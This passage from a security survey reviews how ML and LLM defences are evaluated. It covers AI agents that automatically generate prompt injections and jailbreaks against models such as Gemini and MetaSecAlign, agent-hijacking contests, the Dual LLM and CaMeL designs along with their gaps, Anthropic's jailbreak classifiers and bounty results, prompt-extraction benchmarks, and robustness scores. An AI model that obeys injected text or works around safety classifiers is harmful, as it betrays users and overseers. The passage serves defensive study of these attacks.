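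The language-model judge may also be wrong. Neither method has been validated against human labels, and the judge was one of the seven models tested, so its own answers were among those it judged. Niloy and Rahaman had seen the results before they decided to count partly harmful answers, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The percentages in the strictest column represent very few answers, since 0.4% of 250 is one.

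Adaptive attacks make judging harder because an attacker that learns from a score may learn to fool the judge. When Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ, their reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which achieved nothing useful. For this reason, they checked their successful attacks by hand. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* counted a failure only if at least four of five independent judges agreed. This reduces the influence of any one judge, but judges that share a flaw will still make the same mistake.

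### AI systems that write the attacks

In March 2025, Carlini, Rando and colleagues, in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could tailor attacks to image-classifier defences, which used to require an expert. They filtered more than 600,000 papers down to 46 whose defences they could still run, with 51 working implementations between them, and added 24 simplified defences from a training course. An AI agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if its attack cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was on unaltered images.

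The agent that did best on the course exercises broke 75% of them but only 13% of the real defences. Another agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences (21%). It got 31 running properly, obtained gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a programming library. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. The agents also never found a way round a defence that obscured its gradients. In the final version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that several agents together broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences.

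Language-model defences are often easier for an AI system to attack because the attack can be ordinary prose. According to the workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants read the code of the defences Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT, worked out their hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

*Claudini* (2026) had coding agents design the attack algorithm instead of writing the attack text. The agents began with more than 30 published gradient-based algorithms, then repeatedly changed the code, tested it and kept what worked. The best algorithm made the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign print a chosen word on 100% of 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The agents had developed it only on unrelated models. Against a safety classifier from OpenAI, their best algorithm succeeded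 on 80% of 40 harmful requests, up from 48%.

Most of this progress came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Still, the results weaken the 2025 view that gradient attacks on language models are too unreliable to be very useful. The attacks required access to the model's weights, so they don't directly apply to closed models. *AutoRISE* (2026) uses a similar loop for jailbreaks written in ordinary language. A coding agent rewrites a whole attack program, and three judges score the results.

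The strongest test so far is from November 2026. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. The agents shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and had 320 queries in total for each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, the injected text had to make an assistant call a particular unrelated tool with the right details, which a program could check. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defending model resisted every attempt.

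| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Strongest attacker, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

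Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by the weaker model, so a tester without access to a stronger attacker could easily have called it immune. But another copy of Gemini 4 Argon broke through in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. Agents also did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents that started with no list of strategies left 35% of scenarios unbroken after 150 queries, but only 5% when they could add each successful strategy to a list for later scenarios.

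Human attacks now look weaker by comparison. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a large public contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the contestants hadn't written those attacks for these models, and people who attacked the new models directly might do much better.

The swarm's results don't translate directly into real-world risk. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions to inject, such as logging someone's blood pressure, to separate a model's ability to ignore injected instructions from its ability to recognise harm. A model might have refused a dangerous action. They also switched off Google's protections around its Gemini models. In a smaller test with those protections on and AgentDojo's harmful goals, a version of the swarm using GLM-5.3 beat Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries, compared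 with 2 of 80 for an existing open-source attack. The weaker attacker and lower query limit probably explain part of the drop, but Kurakin and colleagues recommend combining hardened models with other layers of defence.

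## 2023 to 2026: Protecting the system around a language model

Adaptive attackers have beaten nearly every defence that relies on a language model to recognise malicious text and ignore it. Some designers have therefore stopped trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead try to limit the harm a fooled model can do. Vassilev and colleagues cautiously suggested this approach in March 2025. They wrote that existing defences don't fully protect against prompt injection, so designers "may" assume that an attack is possible whenever a model reads untrusted material. They suggested using several models with different permissions, or letting a model reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

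### How often attackers hijack agents

Two months earlier, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published evidence for that assumption. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark on which many of the defences in the previous section had looked strong. Researchers at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, and its scenarios are set in an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank.

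CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the system.

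An average success rate can hide large differences in harm. CAISI assessed five attacker tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% when CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. Large-scale data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI notes that it would do far more damage than the harmless email.

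A later public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, covered more models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped to analyse the results.

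That shows none of the 13 models is immune, but people made an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, so a single success is little evidence of how often attacks work. People found far more successful attacks on some models than on others, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. Testers and criminals who want attacks that work widely would therefore benefit from practising on the most robust model available.

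Models have improved since then, but Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 show that designers still need to assume some injections will succeed.

### One model plans and another reads

In April 2023, the programmer who named prompt injection suggested a way to limit the damage in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). He compared a hijacked assistant to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. An assistant is exposed to this because one model both reads strangers' text and holds the user's permissions.

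Suppose a user asks an email assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes, which other people can edit. In an ordinary assistant, the same model reads the notes and has the tools to fetch files and send email. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes, the model may follow it, using any of those tools.

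Willison's pattern divides the work between two models and a controller, which is an ordinary program:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but never sees the notes. It decides what to do: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it.
2. The controller fetches the notes and stores them under a label, such as $VAR1.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools. The controller stores its answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
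4. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the document called $VAR2 and send it to $VAR3. It sees only the labels.

An instruction in the notes to delete all the user's email now has no effect, because the model that can delete email never reads it. Only the quarantined model does, and it can't delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to this separation. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it on.

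Willison described this solution as "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model would undo the protection. The assistant also mustn't display arbitrary links or images, since a web address can carry stolen data to the attacker's server. The privileged model still follows whatever the user types, so the protection fails if someone persuades the user to paste in malicious text.

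The design had another flaw, which Willison hadn't noticed. An attacker who edits the notes can't change the plan, but can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows the privileged model's plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to address it. CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python (Willison, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025). A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others.

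The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds, which record where a value came from and who may read it. In the example, the tags might look like this:

| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes | A file that others can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| Document's name | The quarantined model, reading the notes | Everyone at the meeting |
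| Address | The quarantined model, reading the notes | Everyone at the meeting |
| Document | The user's drive | The user and Bob |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that checks the tool, the values going into it and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. Suppose the email policy lets a document go only to people who are already allowed to read it. If the notes haven't been tampered with, the address is Bob's and the email goes out. If the attacker has replaced the address, the new one isn't on the document's list of readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email or asks the user first.

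This check works even though the quarantined model was fooled and nobody noticed the attack. The policy compares the address with a list that the attacker can't edit, so rewording the injected text doesn't help. A detector, unlike CaMeL, can be probed for wording that gets through. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99% of injections is still a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

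In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. CaMeL therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth, whereas the detector PIGuard reduced it by nearly half.

### What the guarantee leaves open

CaMeL's main guarantee, as stated in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is that outside text can't make the system call a tool that wasn't already in the plan, as long as the quarantined model doesn't influence which steps the system takes. Some useful requests break this condition. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email from the boss says, the plan has to depend on the email, and the system can't distinguish the boss's instructions from those of someone who has tampered with the message. The problem is worse for agents that operate a computer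 by looking at the screen, since they often can't choose the next step until they have seen the result of the last one.

A plan can also contain branches. For example, a security assistant might be told to disconnect a computer if an alert looks serious. An attacker can then plant a false alert and get the computer disconnected without adding a step to the plan.

Data is protected only against actions that the policies block. In the file example, an attacker could change the document's name instead of Bob's address, and the email policy would let Bob receive the wrong file as long as he was allowed to read it. The policy also would not stop the quarantined model from giving the user a false summary of the notes.

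In the earlier case of the false bank details, CaMeL's tags would record that the account number came from a page that outsiders can edit, and a policy could refuse any payment to such an account. But real suppliers also send their bank details by email, so a strict policy would block those payments too, unless a person approved each one or the system could check the number against a trusted record.

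Somebody has to write and update all these policies, which Debenedetti and colleagues list among CaMeL's limitations. They also list the risk that users who see too many approval requests may start agreeing to everything. Willison shares the worry about tired users, and mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email while jet-lagged a month earlier.

Information can also leak through steps that a program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no", then changes it to "yes" if a secret number is even. If the number is odd, the program skips the change and the flag never gets the secret's tags, yet anyone who sees "no" learns that the number is odd. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a gap of this kind in CaMeL's tracking. One leaked bit hardly matters, but a program that repeated this could reveal much more. But an outsider would find the gap hard to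 exploit, because the privileged model writes the program from the user's request alone, and the attacker would need that program to happen to contain a suitable branch.

CaMeL therefore suits assistants with a limited set of tools and fairly predictable jobs. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes a 2025 paper that similarly concluded that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The paper recommended restricting what each agent can do.

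### Successors and a retest

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so a long job may fail at the last step, after the system has already changed things. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of every path that the program could take, and marks each value with one of four levels of trust:

$$\text{trusted} < \text{user} < \text{untrusted} < \text{quarantined model}$$

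A value calculated from several others takes the highest, and so least trusted, level among them. CaMeLoT then uses a model checker, a program that searches all the paths for a violation of a rule. One such rule is

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{message sent} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

where **AG** means "at every point on every path". If the checker finds a path that breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan.

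Rules can also cover the order of events, for example that nobody may disconnect a computer until the incident team has approved it. CaMeL's own policies can't easily express requirements that span a whole job, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. But CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans because it treats loops as if they could run any number of times. The address in the notes is also unavailable until the plan runs, so the rule above would reject the plan for sending Bob's document even if the notes contained the correct address. Checks that depend on actual values therefore have to stay with CaMeL.

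Other work extends the design to more kinds of system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) considers several agents that pass information to one another. An injection hidden in a database might reach the agent that queries it and then the agent that gives the orders. CaMeL treats the text as untrusted in both agents, so neither agent's plan changes. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes the security policies from the user's request. Users wouldn't have to write the policies themselves, and a third party couldn't influence them if the model saw only the request. However, a badly written policy could still let an attack through.

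*The Framing Gap* (2026) compared CaMeL's central idea with other defences, using injected text that reframed the theft of a secret instead of openly giving orders. These attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with no defence. The rate rose to 38.8% when the model received outside text through a separate channel, and to 32.5% with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. A simple split between a planner and a reader, without CaMeL's tags and policies, stopped the attacks.

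The split succeeded because the model reading the attacker's text never had access to the secret, so more persuasive text wouldn't have helped. The result should therefore hold against adaptive attackers too, if the program enforcing the split has no bugs. The test covered only this kind of theft, not whether an attacker could corrupt that model's answers, which CaMeL's policies are meant to address.

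### Filters against jailbreaks

CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. Against jailbreaks, developers mostly rely on classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs. Such classifiers have no proof of security, and attackers have broken many of them, but they can still make an attack slow and expensive. Vassilev recommended a similar aim when he presented his theorem about guardrails.

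*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which narrows the goal in two ways. The classifiers cover only a few subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that an attack that works only occasionally is much less useful, because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

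To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit high-school chemistry and forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of each kind, and other programs translate them, reword them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier is then trained to check the user's input. A second checks the answer while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off after any token.

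Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It invited 405 people, and the 183 who actively took part spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

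The improved version needed less compute, but its first results came from automated tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

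In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

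The defence had therefore failed by its own standard, though only after a lot of work. Anthropic argues that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in practice it could watch for repeated attempts and update the classifiers in response. These points are fair, but a real attacker could also spend longer than a week and would have no reason to report a success.

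### The second generation

Researchers found more weaknesses in further testing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the original classifiers could miss an answer that looks harmless without the question. The researchers replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but used 50% more compute.

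To save money, they put a cheap classifier in front that sends only suspicious exchanges on to the expensive one. In the final system, the cheap part is a linear probe. While writing an answer, a language model computes a large number of internal signals, and the probe simply adds them up with a weight for each, much as the simple spam filter adds up its words. This costs almost nothing because the model has to compute the signals anyway. If the probe's score is high enough, a second classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

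$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, if the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier can cancel a false alarm from the probe. Combining the two also helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one method produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

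| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

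The final system refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. If the original classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the new ones would add less than 1%.

The evidence on security is thinner. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the final system and found one flaw and no universal jailbreak. One flaw is too few for a reliable comparison with the earlier versions. If the final system had been only as secure as the two-stage version, testers would have found 1.7 flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even at the original design's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the payments also changed between some of the tests.

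Paid testers may miss what a more determined attacker would find. The programme's paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort. The figures for the final system come from the paid programme, so they don't show how well it would withstand those experts.

A successful jailbreak can still leave the attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreak methods to harmless questions from a difficult science test. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right, but only 49% with one method and 32.3% with the other. This loss of accuracy helps the defender, but the gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

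### Holding back a release

A filter that makes an attack harder protects a model only while the attack takes more effort than the answers are worth to the attacker. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model makes the same comparison. More capable models give more valuable answers, so a filter may stop protecting them even if nobody has found a new way round it.

Anthropic acted on this in late 2026 by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the classifiers still fell short of what Anthropic thinks more capable models need. Amodei was describing misuse classifiers in general, so his statement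 doesn't mean that the filters for chemical and biological weapons had weakened. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

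## 2014 to 2026: Scoring one system against several classes of attack

Most products face several classes of attack, and the tests for each give results in different units. A buyer might get a robust accuracy for evasion, a true-positive rate for membership inference and a count of poisoned documents, and still have to decide whether the system is safe enough. Researchers have tried to summarise such results as curves, severity ratings and weighted totals, but every summary omits some information, which may include what matters most to an attacker.

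### Performance against attack strength

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in a journal in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) urged designers to simulate attacks before release instead of waiting for real ones. A designer who tests a spam filter only on current spam learns little about how it will handle later spam, because spammers adapt. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) recounts how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2006. Developers added software to filters to read the images, and spammers then distorted the images so that the software failed.

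The designer should therefore test a range of attack strengths. Biggio and Roli call the resulting graph a security evaluation curve. Its horizontal axis is the attack's strength, such as the size of the change to an input or the number of poisoned training examples, and its vertical axis is the system's performance. These invented figures show the share of spam that two filters catch:

| Words the spammer may add | Filter A | Filter B |
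|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 88% |
| 10 | 40% | 80% |
| 20 | 5% | 65% |

Anyone who tested only at zero or five words would choose filter A. The full curve shows that A's performance drops sharply soon after five words, while B's declines slowly.

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that look for attacks in network traffic. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had the highest clean accuracy, at 99.98%. At the smallest attack strength they tried, its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points, while a neural network kept 95.5%. They attacked the forest only with examples made for the neural network, so an attack designed for the forest might have done more damage.

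A detector's curve is meaningful only at a fixed false-alarm rate, since the detector could otherwise improve its curve by flagging everything. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) plots the share of malicious items caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, for spam, PDF files and handwritten digits.

Each point on a curve is still only an upper limit. Each curve also applies to only one level of attacker knowledge, so Biggio and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation for attackers who know more or less. Curves for different classes of attack can't share a graph, because there is no common unit for comparing ten added words with ten poisoned emails.

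### CLEVER

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score designed not to depend on any particular attack. It estimates the size of the smallest change to an input that could alter the model's answer.

Suppose a classifier's logit for "cat" is 3 points above its logit for "dog". If no change can close that gap faster than 6 points per unit of distance, every change smaller than 0.5 leaves "cat" ahead. For an input *x*<sub>0</sub> that the model assigns to class *c*, the general formula is

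$$\text{CLEVER}(x_0)=\min\left(\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x_0)-f_j(x_0)}{L_j},\;R\right)$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>* and *f<sub>j</sub>* are the logits for the predicted class and another class, and *L<sub>j</sub>* is the steepest slope of the gap between them anywhere within distance *R* of the input. With the true value of *L<sub>j</sub>*, the result would be a certificate. For a large network nobody can easily calculate that value, so CLEVER estimates it:

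1. Choose 1,024 random points within *R* of the input and calculate the slope at each.
2. Keep the steepest slope.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches of points.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 results. This is a standard distribution for maxima that have an upper limit, and the estimate of *L<sub>j</sub>* is that limit.

The scores looked sensible on many networks. For ResNet-50, a large ImageNet classifier, the average L2 score was 0.357 when the attack's target was the least likely class, below the average change of 0.767 that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

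But the original results also contained clear failures. A CLEVER score can't be a valid lower limit if an attack succeeds with a smaller change. This happened on 15% to 25% of images for Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, depending on which wrong answer the attack targeted. Weng and colleagues point out that the differences were fairly small. On one defended MNIST network, however, the average CLEVER score for the least likely class was 3.31, while the attack needed an average change of only 2.35.

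*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) showed that a model can misleadingly get the highest possible CLEVER score if a step is added that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the classifier's answers, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so every gradient CLEVER samples is zero. The same thing can happen by accident when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero, and CLEVER gives no warning.

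In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know about any such step and can replace it with an approximation when calculating gradients. Weng's team did this for an ImageNet classifier that reduced each colour to eight levels. Its score against the runner-up class was 0.102, compared with 0.142 without the rounding, so the rounding no longer inflated the score.

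The fix works, but Athalye and colleagues used the same one to attack defences with shattered gradients. The evaluator has to notice the problem and adapt to it, just as an attacker would, so CLEVER doesn't avoid the main difficulty of testing with attacks. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, still describes the score as an estimate from sampled gradients. A low score can be a useful warning, but a high score doesn't certify that a model is robust.

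### A different measure with the same name

Raj and colleagues also report "CLEVER" scores for each kind of network traffic, and list them among their certified robustness metrics. Their formula is

$$\text{CLEVER}_c=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\|x_i-x_j\|_2$$

This is the average distance between *N* samples of the same class, with *N* set to 100. The formula doesn't include the classifier, so every model gets the same score on the same data.

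The score doesn't measure how far a sample must move to be misclassified either. Suppose a class has three samples, at 0, 10 and 20 on a line, and the classifier switches to another class at 21. The average distance between samples is 13.3, but the sample at 20 has to move only 1 to be misclassified. Raj and colleagues report scores below 1.5 for reconnaissance traffic and above 8 for password-guessing attacks. Those scores measure how spread out each kind of traffic is. Their evidence on robustness comes from the attacks they ran.

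### Three ways to combine attacks of one class

Combining results is easiest when every attack has the same goal. In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. They collected the instructions of 197 custom chatbots and attacked them with 42 prompts in 14 categories, such as asking for a translation or hiding the request in code. An attack counted as a success if the answer reproduced more than about 80% of the hidden text.

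If *S(a)* is the success rate of prompt *a*, and *C* is the set of categories, the benchmark's three summaries are

$$\max_a S(a),\qquad \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\max_{a\in c}S(a),\qquad \frac{\big|\{c\in C:\max_{a\in c}S(a)>0.5\}\big|}{|C|}$$

The first is the success rate of the best prompt. The second is the average success rate of the best prompts from each category. The third is the share of categories whose best prompt works more than half the time. The table gives results for four models, all now old, without any defence.

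| Model | Best prompt | Average of best per category | Categories above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-1106 | 84% | 32% | 7% |
| Gemini-Pro | 95% | 54% | 53% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 95% | 70% | 87% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 99% | 54% | 53% |

With GPT-3.5-1106, a single prompt extracted the instructions from 84% of the chatbots, even though the model looks almost safe in the last column. An attacker needs only that prompt, so the first column matters most to anyone trying to keep instructions secret. The other two columns help a developer estimate how much needs fixing. Blocking one kind of prompt might greatly improve GPT-3.5-1106 but would do little for Llama-2-70b-chat.

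Even the first column understates the worst case, because it uses the same prompt on every chatbot, while an attacker could try all 42 prompts on each chatbot. AutoAttack's rule would account for this, since it counts an input as safe only if every attack on it fails.

The prompts were also fixed in advance. With defensive instructions added, the best prompt's success rate on GPT-4-1106 fell to 3%, averaged over 14 sets of instructions. On GPT-3.5-1106 it fell to 26%, but rose to 53% when Wang and colleagues combined several kinds of attack in one prompt. A low worst-case success rate on a fixed list may therefore only mean that the list is too short to include stronger attacks.

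### Severity ratings

Security teams already rate flaws in ordinary software with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm follows. Under version 3.1, a flaw that a stranger can easily exploit over the internet to read confidential data scores 7.5, or 6.5 if a user has to do something first.

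Such a scale can help a team decide which weakness in a model to deal with first. But CVSS doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. It has only two levels of attack complexity, low and high, so a defence that cut a prompt injection's success rate from 95% to 30% could leave its rating unchanged.

In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) designed a severity score for attacks on machine learning. They weighted the attributes of an attack using the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare attributes in pairs and a calculation turns their judgements into weights. If there were only two attributes, and experts considered an attack's impact three times as important as the access it needs, impact would have a weight of 75% and access 25%.

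Bitton and colleagues also argue that robustness-testing software doesn't measure risk, because it ignores where the model is installed. An intruder who can change a file on a server might do little harm, or might control every future decision if the file holds training data. They therefore extended a tool that maps the routes an intruder could take through a network, adding routes that pass through a model. A severity score rates a kind of attack and doesn't measure how well a particular product resists it, as a robustness test does. The same severe attack can have very different success rates against two products.

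### The Security Posture Score

The Security Posture Score, from June 2026, does combine different classes into one number, for models that make medical predictions. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gives the formula:

$$\text{SPS}=100\,(0.35\,s_{\text{FGSM}}+0.25\,s_{\text{MI}}+0.20\,s_{\text{ECE}}+0.20\,s_{\text{BA}})$$

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first measures resistance to the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from 2014. The second measures resistance to membership inference by shadow models. The third measures calibration, meaning that about 70% of patients given a 70% risk should have the outcome. For the fourth, the tester moves a patient's record in small steps towards the nearest record of the opposite class and counts the steps until the answer changes.

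These are the results for three models that diagnose breast cancer:

| Component | Weight | Logistic regression | Random forest | Hardened tree model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 35% | 0.004 | 0.521 | 1.000 |
| Membership inference | 25% | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| Calibration | 20% | 0.622 | 0.399 | 0.544 |
| Steps to a different answer | 20% | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **56.84** | **71.21** | **90.41** |

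A total of 80 or more earns the verdict "production", 65 to 80 "conditional", and anything lower "not recommended".

The logistic regression model has almost no resistance to the one-step attack but still gets more than half the available marks. The first and last components both concern evasion, and the model scores 0.974 on the one that doesn't use this attack. An attacker would use the method that works, so the 0.974 shouldn't count in the model's favour.

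The attack reduced the random forest to roughly guessing, but the forest still received a "conditional" verdict. Its score of 0.521 on the first component is 1 minus the fall in AUC, which here measures how well the model ranks patients with cancer above those without it. All three models start with an AUC above 0.99, and guessing gives 0.5, so a model that falls to guessing scores about 0.5. The paper describes such a fall as scoring near 0, which contradicts its own formula.

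The hardened model's perfect 1.000 is doubtful for another reason. The model is an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the results of many decision trees. It has no gradient for an attack to follow, so the tester fits a logistic regression model to some of the training data and uses its gradient instead. Eniolade acknowledges that either the adversarial training worked, or the substitute never found a useful direction and the "attack" was little more than noise. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations, although Eniolade later treats the score as confirmation that the defence works. If a better attack cut this component to 0.5, the total would fall to 72.9 and the verdict to "conditional".

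Specialists in medicine, regulation and security set the weights, but the weights allow some odd outcomes. A model with no resistance to the one-step attack could still score 65 and get a "conditional" verdict. A model that scored zero on the last component could reach 80 and get "production". The score also leaves out poisoning and model extraction, while it includes calibration, which is important to doctors but isn't resistance to an attack.

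The score takes little effort to calculate. Eniolade gave AI agents the written specification, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their audits correctly. The method is therefore easy to repeat, but an agent that follows the specification will also repeat the weak attacks in it.

### What an average rewards

Suppose two systems receive scores for resistance to three classes of attack:

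| | Evasion | Poisoning | Prompt injection | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

System A has the higher average score but almost no defence against prompt injection. The average would be a fair summary if attackers picked a class of attack at random, but attackers who can choose will use prompt injection, and System B is much safer against them.

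Changing the weights helps only if someone guesses the weak class in advance. With the other two weights equal, B overtakes A once prompt injection counts for more than 37.5% of the total. But those weights would hide a weakness in another class.

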